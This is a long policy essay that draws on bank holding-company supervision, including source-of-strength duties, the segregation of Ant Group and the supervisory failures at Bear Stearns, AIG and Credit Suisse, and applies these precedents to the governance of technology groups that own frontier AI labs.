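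The lender also needs the FDIC's approval to change its business plan materially or to buy important services from its parent. For the first three years, it needs approval to replace a director or senior executive. According to the eCFR's *Written agreement*, the FDIC can also require an individual who controls the parent to sign the agreement. That could matter for a technology group whose founder controls most of the votes.

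These parents also have a statutory duty. The U.S. Code's *Source of strength* applies it to any company that controls an insured bank outside a bank holding company, although Levitin writes that the 2010 law does not apply to these parents. The written agreement makes the duty much more specific, but Levitin warns that it could still fail in bankruptcy court if the FDIC has not set an amount.

The FDIC can require all this because it is giving the group something valuable, either deposit insurance or permission to buy an insured lender. Companies that owned such lenders before April 2021 are exempt. An AI law that similarly exempted existing owners of labs would miss nearly every group that matters today.

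### Who stands behind a safety framework?

Silicon Valley Bank's published plan for its own failure described its parent as a source of strength, but that description did not oblige the parent to do anything. A lab's safety framework can have the same weakness if its promises depend on the lab's parent.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each published or updated a framework in February 2025. Developers have since revised several of these documents, and California has required large developers to have one since January 2026, so the current wording may differ. But the 2025 versions show how the companies divided responsibility when they were free to choose.

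Under Google DeepMind's framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to councils within Google DeepMind and Google, and Alphabet's board had no role. Alphabet could tell Google to follow the framework, but that is different from promising to do so.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each at the top of their group, so their frameworks came from the parent. Microsoft gave decisions about deploying risky models to the executives responsible for its AI governance, or to people they chose. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. Amazon said it would not deploy models that exceeded certain danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards. These commitments are a stronger starting point than a subsidiary's promise, but none of the three listed the subsidiaries that had to comply or made a particular board member responsible.

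xAI's framework of August 2025 was better in one respect, because the company said it intended to assign an "owner" to each major risk. But SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The August framework could not have committed SpaceX, which did not yet own the company. A new parent can adopt the old promises, weaken them or move the work elsewhere. A bank's new owner would have had to satisfy a regulator before the purchase.

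### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's parent, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, has explicit power over safety. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation held only about 26% of the shares but kept control because it can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated terms before allowing the change. Delaware's statement of no objection puts the Safety and Security Committee under the foundation, not the business. The committee can review safety practices at OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's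 mission, not the shareholders' profits. California reached similar terms in a memorandum of understanding.

These powers go further than anything in the 2025 frameworks of the other groups, and two public officials can hold OpenAI to the terms. The main weakness is that the foundation and the business began with the same directors, except for the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The agreement gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the business's board. It is also less clear how the committee would stop a dangerous internal use of a model, since the halting power Delaware describes concerns releases.

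Other groups could copy the committee, but not the way it is enforced. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because its parent is a charity that needed their consent. Alphabet and Amazon are ordinary companies, so a legislature would have to create an equivalent power.

### What Parent would have to promise

The following table applies the bank duties to Parent. The AI versions are inferences from banking, not existing proposals.

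| Duty in banking | Duty for Parent |
|---|---|
| Approval to own a bank | Get approval before taking control of any company that holds a frontier model |
| Enforcement of group-wide policies | Sign Lab's safety framework and apply it to every company with a copy |
| Suitable directors | Name one director who is responsible for compliance and can stop a release |
| Support for the bank | Reserve a fixed amount of money and chips for safety work |
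| Approval of acquisitions and changes of plan | Get approval before moving or selling Lab, its models or its training team; the new owner takes on the same duties |

Parent should sign an agreement with the supervisor as well as with Lab. If only Lab could enforce Parent's promises, Parent could tell Lab not to. Levitin makes the same point about banks, which would never sue the parent that controls them unless a receiver had taken over.

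Signing the framework does not have to make Parent liable for everything Lab does. Levitin gives the example of payday lenders, whose controlling shareholders can be liable for breaches of consumer finance law but not for a customer's fall on the premises. Similarly, Parent could be answerable if Lab or Platform broke the framework, but not if Lab failed to pay its rent.

The Colonial case suggests that the promises should be precise. Parent could promise that Lab's safety work will get $60 million a year and 2,000 of the 50,000 chips that Cloud has assigned to Lab. The supervisor could check both figures, and Lab could plan its tests around them. A promise of "adequate resources" would be nearly useless. Both amounts would need regular review, since a reserve that is generous for one model may be too small for the next.

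MCorp shows why the parent's duties should be in the statute. The Federal Reserve had to argue that its general power to stop unsafe practices allowed it to demand money from a parent. A legislature that wants Parent to reserve chips for safety can avoid this argument by saying so in the law. It could also let the supervisor impose some of the European sanctions, such as suspending Parent's votes in Lab. Parent could then not replace Lab's directors for refusing an order to hand over a model.

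### Moving the training team into Cloud

Suppose Parent decides that Lab's training team would work faster inside Cloud. On 1 July, Parent moves the team there, along with 45,000 of Lab's 50,000 chips and 25 of its 30 safety engineers. Lab keeps its name, its safety framework and the model it has already released.

Under California's law, the effect depends partly on how much computation Cloud uses to train the next model. If Cloud plans to use more than 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer itself. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework, but that framework can make weaker promises than Lab's. If Cloud uses only 8 × 10^25 operations, it is not a frontier developer. Lab still is, because of its earlier model, but it no longer has the team that trains new models.

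Having Parent sign would solve most of this problem, because Lab's framework would apply to Cloud from the first day. The same director would remain responsible and could not say the matter now belonged to another company.

The reserve of chips would stay the same size only if Parent had worded its promise carefully. When Lab was left with 5,000 chips, the reserve would fall from 2,000 to 200 if Parent had promised 4% of Lab's chips, but it would stay at 2,000 if the 4% applied to all the chips the group uses to develop frontier models.

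The safety engineers are a harder problem. Lab's released model still has users, so its emergency plan needs 20 safety engineers, but only five remain. Under the duty to get approval, Parent would have had to show the supervisor its plan for the move before 1 July. The supervisor could have approved the move on condition that Parent first hired 15 more safety engineers for Lab. It should not let Lab rely on the 25 who moved to Cloud, since Cloud might need them on the same day as Lab.

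Such a rule would burden companies, which reorganise often and usually for ordinary reasons. The supervisor should therefore have a deadline. European authorities must decide on a holding company's application within six months, but that would be far too long for an AI group. Thirty days might be enough if the supervisor already had a team that knew the group. Companies could be allowed to make small changes just by giving notice.

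If Parent sold Lab to another group, the buyer would have to sign the agreement before the sale. Under this rule, SpaceX would have had to accept or renegotiate xAI's promises before taking control of it. But the rule would not stop Lab's researchers from resigning and starting their own company. The old agreement would bind them only if they took a model with them or Parent controlled the new company.

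### Does Parent know enough?

The directors of a large technology group may know very little about dangerous AI models, even if they know a great deal about selling computing power. Making them responsible for Lab's safety could make Lab less safe. A director who did not understand a test might approve an unsafe model, or might overrule Lab's experts because the law assigned the decision to directors. Parent also has commercial interests in Platform and Cloud that Lab's safety staff do not share.

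Bank regulators have faced much the same problem with commercial owners, such as carmakers. They hold the parent responsible for its lender but limit its control, and they do not expect it to run the lender itself. The FDIC asks the parent for information and financial support, but prevents it from filling half the lender's board. It also requires approval before the lender hires a senior executive who has recently worked elsewhere in the group.

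Under European law, a holding company can be exempt from approval if, among other conditions, it takes no management, operational or financial decisions affecting the group or its banks, and a bank in the group has the authority and means to ensure that everyone complies. The principle is that a parent may leave supervision of the group to people who know the business if it also gives them the power to do it.

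This reply works less well for AI than for banking. A carmaker can put $100 million into its lender without understanding the loans it makes, but Parent's director would sometimes have to judge whether a test result was serious enough to delay a product. The director would at least need independent technical advice, and Lab's safety staff should be able to go directly to the supervisor if they think the director has ignored them.

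Many of Parent's duties need no expertise in machine learning. Its director can check whether Platform's copy still has its filters, whether the 2,000 chips are available and whether Lab has 20 engineers. If Parent cannot judge more technical questions, it can give Lab a veto over who receives the model and promise not to overrule it. If Parent keeps that decision, it remains responsible despite its lack of knowledge and should appoint a director who is better able to decide.

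## Three ways to treat a group that mixes regulated and ordinary business

Making Parent answerable for Lab assumes that Lab should stay in the group and keep working with Cloud and Platform. A legislature could instead order Parent to sell Lab, or let Parent keep it but cut most of its ties to the other companies. Financial regulators already face this choice with technology groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have stakes in banks alongside their shopping and messaging businesses. These groups are the closest precedent for a frontier lab inside a large technology group.

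In 2022 Ehrentraud and colleagues divided the options into restriction, segregation and inclusion. They wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the BIS, but the views were their own.

### The case for and against each approach

Restriction bars a group from combining regulated and ordinary business. American law does not let banks run significant commercial businesses, although commercial firms can own industrial loan companies. Restriction would remove most of the risk that comes from combining finance with commerce. Ehrentraud and colleagues reject it for technology groups as too intrusive, because the public might lose useful innovations and have fewer firms to choose from. They give it only a paragraph and don't weigh those losses against the risks. Rejecting restriction may be fair for payments, but that leaves open whether it would suit a business whose failures could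 do far more harm.

Segregation lets one group do both kinds of business, but the group must put its financial companies under a separate holding company. The holding company meets capital and other requirements for the whole financial part, and barriers limit its dealings with the rest of the group. Under the strictest version, ring-fencing, the financial companies could not use the group's shared computer systems or customer data, could do little business with sister companies, and would have some protection from the parent's influence. The Tripartite Group preferred a form of segregation for mixed conglomerates, and the Federal Reserve's order on General Electric Capital had elements of segregation.

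Segregation is attractive mainly because it is simple. A supervisor can concentrate on the financial part of the group without having to understand a worldwide business in shopping, advertising and cloud computing. But the barriers may fail in a crisis, and strict limits on sharing data and systems could drive a technology group out of finance, which would have much the same result as restriction. Ehrentraud and colleagues add that a ban on sharing data also limits what customers can do with their own data.

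Inclusion applies rules to the whole group and makes the parent responsible for them. The financial companies may still have their own holding company, but the rules control their dealings with the rest of the group instead of preventing most of them. Ehrentraud and colleagues would require the parent to do the following, among other things:

- map how the financial and commercial companies depend on each other, and rank each dependency by the harm a failure would cause
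- test how the financial companies would cope if a shared service stopped
- record which companies share data, for what purpose and with what limits
- limit the number of directors who sit on both its own board and a subsidiary's

In slides from July 2022, Ehrentraud and colleagues called this approach "consolidation". The name is a little misleading, because most of these groups would not have to meet a group-wide capital requirement. The main risks come from shared systems, conflicts of interest and misuse of data, and more capital would do little to reduce them.

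Inclusion fits the way technology groups work and keeps more of the benefits of sharing. It is also the most complicated approach, and it could be a disproportionate burden on a group that does little financial business. Ehrentraud and colleagues would therefore apply it only to groups that pass a threshold, such as 20% of assets or revenue in finance, or $5 billion of assets. They suggest several thresholds, any one of which would bring a group under the approach, because a group can easily arrange its business to stay below a single one. They do not choose outright between segregation and inclusion, but they spend much of the paper on how inclusion would operate.

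### China and Ant Group

China chose segregation. Rules its central bank published in September 2020 require a company to apply for a licence as a financial holding company if it controls at least two different types of financial institution and they are large enough. A bank meets the size test if it has more than 500 billion yuan of assets, and other institutions meet it with more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). A separate test covers assets that institutions manage for clients.

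The licensed company may only own and manage other companies, and non-financial business can make up no more than 15% of the group's assets. The group can have at most three levels of companies. The financial institutions may not own shares in each other or in their parent. BCCI would have broken this last rule if it did buy control of itself.

Ehrentraud and colleagues found two weaknesses in these rules. The list of financial institutions does not explicitly include payment companies, although regulators can add to it. The detailed requirements cover dealings among the financial companies but include little on dealings with the rest of a wider group. A technology group could therefore put its lenders in a neat structure and still run them on computer systems that the central bank does not oversee.

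Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, was the obvious candidate for a licence. It used to judge whether a customer was creditworthy, arrange the loan and hand it to one of more than 100 partner banks, which bore the risk (Shi, 2026, *Ant Group's Quiet Return*). In 2020 regulators stopped a stock market listing that would have valued Ant at $313 billion. They then required it to become a financial holding company, according to China Banking News' *China Everbright Group and CITIC Group Apply for Conversion*.

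Ant first planned to move only its financial operations into a holding company, which would have left its other businesses outside the structure. The Standard's *Ant mulls restructuring to placate regulators* lists the financial operations as payments, lending, insurance, wealth management and the online lender MYbank. Gong's *Ant's sweeping overhaul offers little clarity on delayed IPO* describes a later plan in which Ant Group itself would become the holding company. That would have put the whole company under the limit on non-financial business.

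Ant probably never got the licence. In June 2022 three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the central bank had accepted Ant's application (*China's central bank accepts Ant's application for financial holding company*). State-backed media denied the story, and Ant told reporters that it had no timetable for applying, according to The Edge Singapore. The first two licences had gone to state-owned companies that March (Caixin's *China Approves First Two Financial Holding Companies* (2022)), and a third went to the state-owned China Merchants Group in September. Those were still the only three in April 2026, when regulators in Beijing told 205 firms to drop "financial holding" from their names (Caixin's *China orders 205 firms to drop financial holding from names* (2026)). Shi wrote in August 2026 that the restructuring had turned Ant into a financial holding company, but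 Ant probably took on many of the obligations of one without the licence.

Under the restructuring, Ant moved its main lending products into a subsidiary with its own capital, the central bank became Ant's supervisor, and its founder, Jack Ma, gave up control. In 2023 the government fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, about $1 billion. By then a share buyback implied that Ant was worth about $79 billion, down from an estimated $280 billion before the failed listing.

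Some of that loss is what Ehrentraud and colleagues feared segregation would cause. A former adviser to Ant told Shi that the overhaul had broken the link between payments, lending and wealth management that had let Ant lend on a bank's scale with a technology company's profit margins. But Ant was also the target of a wider campaign against Chinese technology companies, so nobody can say how much of the lost value resulted from segregation.

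Even the boundary of the group is now unclear. Shi describes Ant International, which runs the payments business abroad, as independent since 2024. Xinhua's *Ant International raises 1.2 bln USD for global expansion* (July 2026) still called Ant Group the parent of Ant International. A supervisor of the whole group would need to know which description is right before deciding whether to ask Ant Group about the foreign business.

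Ant has since become an AI developer. According to Shi, it spent 35 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on AI research in 2025 and trains models with a trillion parameters, which it releases openly. Its payments and finance businesses fund this work. A barrier around lending does not control these models, because they are on the ordinary-business side. A group with both a lender and a frontier lab would need a second barrier elsewhere, and some products would have to cross both. In June 2026, for example, Ant rebuilt Alipay around an AI agent that can buy a mutual fund for its user.

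### A payments group that nobody supervises as a whole

The European Union has not adopted any of the three approaches for technology groups. In a 2026 paper that gives their views and not the ECB's, Athanassiou and colleagues describe a large, unnamed listed payments group. It holds several payment licences and a licence for reinsurance (insuring other insurers), and it operates in more than ten EU countries. It serves over a million companies and hundreds of financial institutions, and many banks say its services would be difficult or impossible to replace.

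Each of the group's licences comes with a supervisor. But because the group does not own a bank, no authority supervises the whole group, and it has no college of supervisors, which even BCCI had from 1987.

Another of their cases suggests how a group might get around a holding company. In it, a group with a parent outside the EU has a European holding company for its bank, its investment firm and an insurance intermediary. The foreign parent also directly owns a crypto-asset company in the EU, which customers reach through the bank's app. This is legal because the EU requires a European holding company only for banks and investment firms.

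The arrangement can greatly reduce the capital that the group needs. Suppose the bank lends the crypto company €100 million, which the crypto company spends on crypto-assets in the riskiest regulatory category. The bank treats this as an ordinary loan, with a risk weight between 20% and 150%. If the bank must hold capital of 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs between €1.6 million and €12 million for the loan. If the crypto company were inside the European holding company, the group would have to apply a risk weight of 1,250% to the crypto-assets and would need €100 million. Athanassiou and colleagues suggest only that the rules would allow such a loan, not that the group has made one.

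They propose that large and complex groups put their financial activities under one holding company or, failing that, under a single licence. The group would need capital and cash in proportion to its overall risk and have to give notice of major changes. A college would bring together the authorities that oversee the group's finances and its treatment of customers. European authorities could supervise the most important groups directly.

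In *The growth of big techs in the financial sector*, Collot, Machover and Rocher (2024) of the French banking supervisor found that a mainly non-financial group can easily get around the existing consolidation rules by growing in separate pieces. They too would require such groups to gather their significant financial activities in one structure. If the combined risks resembled a bank's, banking rules would apply to everything in that structure.

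Both proposals use a holding company, as segregation does, but without strict ring-fencing. Athanassiou and colleagues say that supervisors can now do little more than use persuasion, collect information from a group's licensed partners and issue guidelines to them. Persuasion sometimes works. Supervisors eventually persuaded one unlicensed firm, which offered loans, insurance and investments from more than ten licensed partners through a single app, to get its own licences.

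### What each approach would require of the example group

Applied to the example group, the three approaches would divide responsibility as follows. These versions are inferences from finance, not existing proposals.

| Company | Restriction | Segregation | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Sells Lab and may not own another lab | Owns Lab through a separate AI holding company and stays out of its safety decisions | Answers for every copy of the model in the group |
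| Lab | Follows its safety framework as an independent company | Follows its framework and keeps the weights behind the barrier | Follows its framework and approves other companies' safeguards |
| Cloud | Supplies chips like any other seller; may not train frontier models | Supplies separate chips at market prices | Shares chips freely but records who uses them |
| Platform | Is an ordinary customer | Uses the model only on Lab's machines | May hold a copy with Lab's safeguards |
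| Startup | Is an ordinary customer | Same as Platform | Owes nothing until it receives a copy, then the same as Platform |

**Lab as an independent company.** If Parent had to sell Lab, Lab could refuse to let Platform remove the filters, and no common owner could overrule it. That is an advantage, but Lab would lose its main source of money. Lab earns $300 million a year and spends $1.2 billion on research, so Parent must be covering at least $900 million. New investors might provide that, but they would probably want Lab to release products sooner. Lab would also lose any discount on Cloud's chips and any special access to Platform's data.

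Parent could recover much of its influence by contract. Cloud might agree to supply all of Lab's chips for ten years in return for a copy of every model. Parent would own no shares in Lab, but Lab would rely on Cloud for its chips and could hardly risk offending Parent. For this reason, American bank regulators look at business dealings as well as shares, and an AI law that relied on restriction would need to do the same.

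It would also be harder to find out what Platform was doing. In one of the European cases, a messaging app without a financial licence offered a payment service through a licensed partner. When the supervisor in one of the app's largest markets asked about the service, the firm behind the app refused to share information, and the partner's supervisor knew little about it. An independent Platform could likewise refuse to discuss its version of the model unless it had duties of its own.

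The law would also have to define "ordinary business". A bank regulator can list the activities that count as banking, but a frontier lab may sell a chatbot, write software for customers and run a store for other companies' programs, and it is not obvious which of these it would have to give up. Under this approach, Alphabet would presumably have to divest Google DeepMind.

**Lab behind barriers.** Under segregation, Parent would keep Lab and any other unit that trains or alters frontier models in an AI holding company. The cost would depend on how strict the barriers were. Suppose Lab needs all of its 50,000 chips on the 180 days a year when it trains a large model, and 20,000 on the other 185. If the companies share chips, Cloud can rent the spare 30,000 to customers on those other days, earning about $266 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. If the chips had to stay behind the barrier,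 the group would lose that income, which is nearly as much as Lab earns but only 1.3% of Cloud's revenue. A looser barrier could avoid most of the loss by letting Cloud rent out the chips after erasing everything on them.

Strict segregation would make some products impossible. In the earlier transfer example, Platform needed its own copy of the model because it could not send its users' private messages to Lab without the users' consent. If it could not have a copy, it would have to get that consent, train on something else or do without the product.

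The example of the crypto company suggests how Parent might evade the barrier. Parent could set up a new company, Lab Two, directly under itself and outside the AI holding company. Lab Two could distil Lab's model and sell the result through Lab's app. If the law named only Lab, Lab Two would be outside the barrier. The law should therefore determine which companies belong inside the barrier by what they do with frontier models, including distilling them, and not by their position in the group.

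**Safety duties across the group.** Inclusion would let Cloud and Lab go on sharing chips, and Platform could still have its own copy. The main burdens would be record-keeping, testing and delay. In the transfer example, Platform lost two months because it had to repair its version before releasing it.

Ehrentraud and colleagues would place the new group-wide duties only on the parent, because it can direct all the other companies. They think that supervising ordinary subsidiaries directly would complicate matters and, as the Tripartite Group also feared, might encourage people to take risks. They make an exception for companies that supply essential technology to banks, and Cloud would be a natural exception in an AI law. But Platform also needs direct duties once it has a copy of the weights, because an engineer there could leak them even if Parent did everything right.

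A company could avoid inclusion by leaving the group. For example, Parent might sell Platform, along with its copy, to a buyer that no AI supervisor oversees. Partial ownership is also a problem. Ehrentraud and colleagues discuss a joint venture owned equally by two companies, neither of which controls it. They would consider counting the whole venture when deciding whether a group passes the thresholds, but they acknowledge that the parent company might be unable to make it follow the group's rules. Parent could have the same difficulty with Startup. Duties that stay with the copy would address both problems.

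The three approaches can be combined. Lab's weights could stay behind a strict barrier, while chips could move freely with a record of who used them. Parent could be answerable for both. The group would keep most of the $266 million from renting out spare chips, and Platform could still use the model on Lab's machines. The group would lose only the products that need a separate copy of the model. This seems better than a complete ring-fence or a rule that treats chips and weights alike.

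### Businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI

Lab earns at most 1.5% of the group's revenue. Most of Cloud's customers might be shops, hospitals and banks that want somewhere to run their software, and Platform mainly helps people keep up with their friends. Group-wide rules would give an AI supervisor some authority over all of this because of one small company. People could reasonably worry that officials would use this authority for other purposes.

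The financial precedents partly support that worry. Ehrentraud and colleagues began with threats to the financial system, but their rules would also cover unfair competition, protection of personal data and unethical uses of a platform. These may deserve rules, but they have little to do with whether a bank fails. Ant's experience is more troubling. Its troubles began with consumer loans, yet in October 2025, according to Shi, a directive from Beijing made it abandon preparations for a stablecoin licence in Hong Kong within days. (A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a steady value.) The Chinese government has more power over companies than most governments do, so this is weak evidence about what an American or European supervisor would do. It does show that authority over one part of a group can spread to others.

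Ehrentraud and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they would exempt groups with little financial business. This solution does not transfer well to AI, because a 20% revenue test would exempt the example group, as would the EU's 40% test. A test based on total AI spending would cover the group, and each company's duties could still depend on its access to the model.

Most companies would then have very little to do. Suppose a group has 439 subsidiaries, the median that Sáez and Gutiérrez found for the largest listed groups, and only four can hold or alter a frontier model. The other 435 could each sign an annual statement that they have no copy of a frontier model and have not trained one. If each statement takes two hours at $150 an hour, the annual cost is about $130,000. The supervisor could check only a sample. Rules about directors and managers could be similarly light. Ehrentraud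 and colleagues do not want governance requirements to stop the non-financial subsidiaries from hiring talented people, and an AI supervisor has no reason to approve the appointment of the head of Platform's advertising team.

Collot and colleagues suggest introducing the rules in stages, with consolidated requirements for payment businesses and common European rules for non-bank lenders first, and a mandatory new group structure later. This gives regulators time to find out whether the heavier rules are necessary. An AI law could similarly begin with a list of the group's models and add barriers only if the list showed that copies were moving too freely. But the group cannot reliably recover a copy that gets out during the first stage, so the law should require approval for transfers of weights from the start, even if all the other rules come later.

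Supervisors will sometimes find it hard to tell which businesses are ordinary. Alipay was mainly a payment app until Ant rebuilt it around an AI agent, and a supervisor who had classed it as ordinary would have had to reconsider. But if every product that used a model came under full supervision, the supervisor would soon be responsible for nearly everything the group did. The law should reserve the heavier duties for companies that can alter a model or remove its safeguards. If Platform only sends questions to Lab's machines, with the filters in place, the supervisor can ask Lab about the safeguards and doesn't need to inspect the social network.

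## How group supervision performed in practice

Group-wide rules need an authority that can supervise the whole group, and segregation needs at least someone to check the barriers. Bear Stearns, AIG and Credit Suisse each had a group-wide supervisor, and all three still needed rescuing. Their cases provide evidence of how well group supervision works, which BCCI's could not because nobody was responsible for BCCI as a whole.

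### Bear Stearns and the SEC's voluntary programme

The SEC began supervising whole investment-bank groups in 2004 because European authorities insisted on group-wide supervision. The banks could choose their supervisor, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis. They owned small deposit-taking companies. If a group made its company a commercial bank, the Federal Reserve would supervise the group, and if it made the company a thrift (a savings bank), the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would. The banks lobbied the SEC to create a third option.

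The SEC had no express legal authority to make these groups accept supervision, so its programme was voluntary. To encourage groups to join, the SEC let each member use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its brokerage firm needed, which the SEC expected would lower the requirement.

Barr (2011) recounts in *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* that Federal Reserve staff tried in January 2008 to find out why no investment bank had chosen the Federal Reserve as its supervisor. They interviewed five firms that the Federal Reserve already supervised and four that had chosen the SEC. The main reason was that the Federal Reserve's supervision was more comprehensive. This suggests that firms with a choice will tend to avoid the most thorough supervisor. It does not prove that the banks had something to hide, since thorough supervision takes even a careful firm time and money.

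Bear Stearns joined the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entity program in November 2005. In the week of 10 March 2008 its lenders refused to renew even loans backed by safe collateral, and JP Morgan Chase bought it with financial support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) gives the most detailed account of the supervision.

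The SEC's staff knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed and that its assets were about 33 times its capital. They also knew that the bank had too few people controlling its mortgage risks, and that these people sometimes lacked expertise and worked close to the traders they were checking. The staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgages or its debts. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the inspector general, found no sign that they had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008. They acted as though they could not ask for more capital while the bank's capital ratio was above the required 10%.

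By Bear Stearns's own figures, its capital ratio never fell below 10%. A numerical limit can help a supervisor justify an unpopular order, but here it seems to have given the SEC's staff a reason not to issue one. Bear Stearns had also raised its cash and similar assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to as much as $21 billion in early March 2008. But the SEC had planned for a year in which nobody would lend to the bank without collateral, and its rules on cash did not allow for even a week in which lenders refused good collateral too.

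The SEC's programme had about 25 staff. Thirteen monitored the banks in teams of three, whereas the New York Fed later had an average of 21 people on each of its largest groups. Seven other SEC staff were inspectors, whose division took over inspections in March 2007 and had not completed one 18 months later. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before finishing its initial inspections.

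Information did not move well within the SEC either, which shows that making one agency responsible for a group does not ensure that anyone there sees the whole group. A separate division, which reviewed companies' public filings, did not know what the monitors were receiving. The division took seven and a half months to question Bear Stearns about its exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). The bank replied more than three months late, and the second reviewer finished reviewing the reply on 2 April, after the bank had collapsed.

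SEC chairman Christopher Cox blamed the lack of legal powers. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", because a bank could leave whenever it liked. The FCIC disagreed, concluding that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it" (quoted in ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*). It thought the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices.

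Cox was partly right, but he probably overstated his case. A bank that left would have lost its favourable capital rule and faced restrictions in Europe unless it found another group supervisor. The SEC could therefore have used the threat of these consequences to press banks, but there is little evidence that it tried. The scope of its supervision was adequate, and it had much of the important information. Its main faults were that it had too few staff and was unwilling to act, and its weak powers made both problems worse. The inspector general did not try to establish whether better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns.

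By the end of September 2008 the programme had no banks left to supervise directly, and Cox was closing it. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved to Federal Reserve supervision, which they had long opposed.

### AIG and its small savings bank

AIG, an insurance group, had $1 trillion of assets at the end of 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the whole group because AIG owned a thrift. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), by the OTS's regional director, puts the thrift's assets at $1.1 billion, or about 0.1% of the group's.

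The trouble came largely from AIG Financial Products, a unit that did much of its business in London. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's losses if a debt goes bad. By December 2005, when it decided to stop selling them, it had $80 billion of these commitments, all guaranteed by AIG. When the mortgages behind them lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the buyers could demand more collateral than AIG had the cash to provide. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took about 80% of the company.

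Finn defends the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by arguing that Congress had told it to protect thrifts, not their parent companies or the financial system. AIG Financial Products had no dealings with AIG's thrift. In September 2008 the OTS required the thrift to get OTS clearance before doing business with its affiliates, so it did try to protect the company it thought it was responsible for.

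The FCIC's *September 2008* takes a harsher view. The OTS had spent years persuading the European Union (EU) that it could supervise AIG as a whole, and had promised continuous reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. The EU accepted this in January 2007. Finn replies, correctly, that European recognition gave the OTS no new powers under American law, but the OTS had already been examining Financial Products without them. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the FCIC that he had never been sure what authority the agency had over Financial Products.

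The reviews were late or shallow. In March 2006 the OTS told AIG's board about weaknesses in Financial Products' risk management. Early in 2007 it recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its models. That July, after a limited review, it decided that the risk from the swaps was too small to measure, and it postponed a closer look. A week later Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. The OTS lowered its rating of AIG in March 2008 but didn't begin a detailed review of the swaps until September, ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for a rescue.

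The OTS did not lack information, since AIG had published the total amount of its swaps in its annual reports. When the New York Fed set up a small team to study AIG in August 2008, the OTS told the team that it was generally comfortable with AIG's supply of cash. Within weeks, a New York Fed analyst had listed six reasons for concern, including the collateral that a downgrade would trigger. The risks were easier to see in 2008 than in 2005, since AIG had by then reported billions of dollars of losses. Still, the OTS had supervised AIG for eight years, and Reich said that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large the swap liabilities were.

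The OTS had also held a supervisory college every year from 2006, with foreign supervisors and American state insurance regulators. The state regulators had missed risks at the insurers they supervised. AIG's insurers lent out securities in return for cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities that were hard to sell when the borrowers wanted their cash back. Finn writes that this portfolio reached $90 billion and that the state regulators had approved the arrangements. A better supervisor for Financial Products would therefore have dealt with only part of AIG's problem.

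The most serious problem was probably staffing. Reich admitted that an organisation like his, which he compared to "a gnat on an elephant", could not supervise AIG. Confusion about the agency's scope made this worse. The agency's reluctance to act was also a problem. Consumer Watchdog reports that Scott Polakoff, its acting director in 2009, said the agency should have taken "an entirely different approach" in 2004.

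The FCIC accuses AIG of selecting a weak regulator. The rules did differ in a way AIG could exploit. GAO notes that the parents of banks had capital requirements much like those of banks, while regulators judged the capital of thrifts' parents case by case. AIG may have had ordinary commercial reasons for wanting a thrift. But its choice affected more than the OTS's own reviews, because once the European Union had accepted the OTS as AIG's group supervisor, it had less reason to demand a better one.

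### Credit Suisse and a supervisor that kept looking

Credit Suisse was under mandatory supervision by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had clear authority over the whole group and worked with foreign authorities in a college of supervisors. The bank still had years of scandals and losses, including about $5.5 billion in 2021 when its client Archegos, an investment firm, could not pay its debts. Customers began withdrawing huge sums in October 2022. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced the bank's sale to its main rival, UBS, for 3 billion francs.

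FINMA published its own review of the case that December. Between 2018 and 2022 it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and identified 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risks. Over the years it had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank. FINMA had found many of the right problems, but the bank did not fix enough of them.

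FINMA concluded that it needed stronger powers. It could not fine a bank, and Swiss law had no system for making named senior managers responsible for particular risks. These gaps are real, but FINMA had a reason to stress them because it was explaining its own failure. It could already restrict a bank's business and ban individuals from senior posts.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's managers were mostly to blame for the bank's collapse. It also criticised FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, for a 2017 concession that softened the effect of new rules for valuing the parent bank's subsidiaries. The concession made the parent bank appear to have more capital, much as double gearing (counting the same capital twice within a group) does.

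FINMA's main problems were its limited powers and its reluctance to use them. Scope, information and staff seem to have been smaller problems. Like Bear Stearns, Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until its last days, so FINMA could not point to a simple breach.

### Statistical evidence that supervision works

Collapses are a biased sample of how supervision performed, because a collapse that a supervisor prevents does not lead to an official inquiry. Statistical studies cover many more banks, most of which did not fail.

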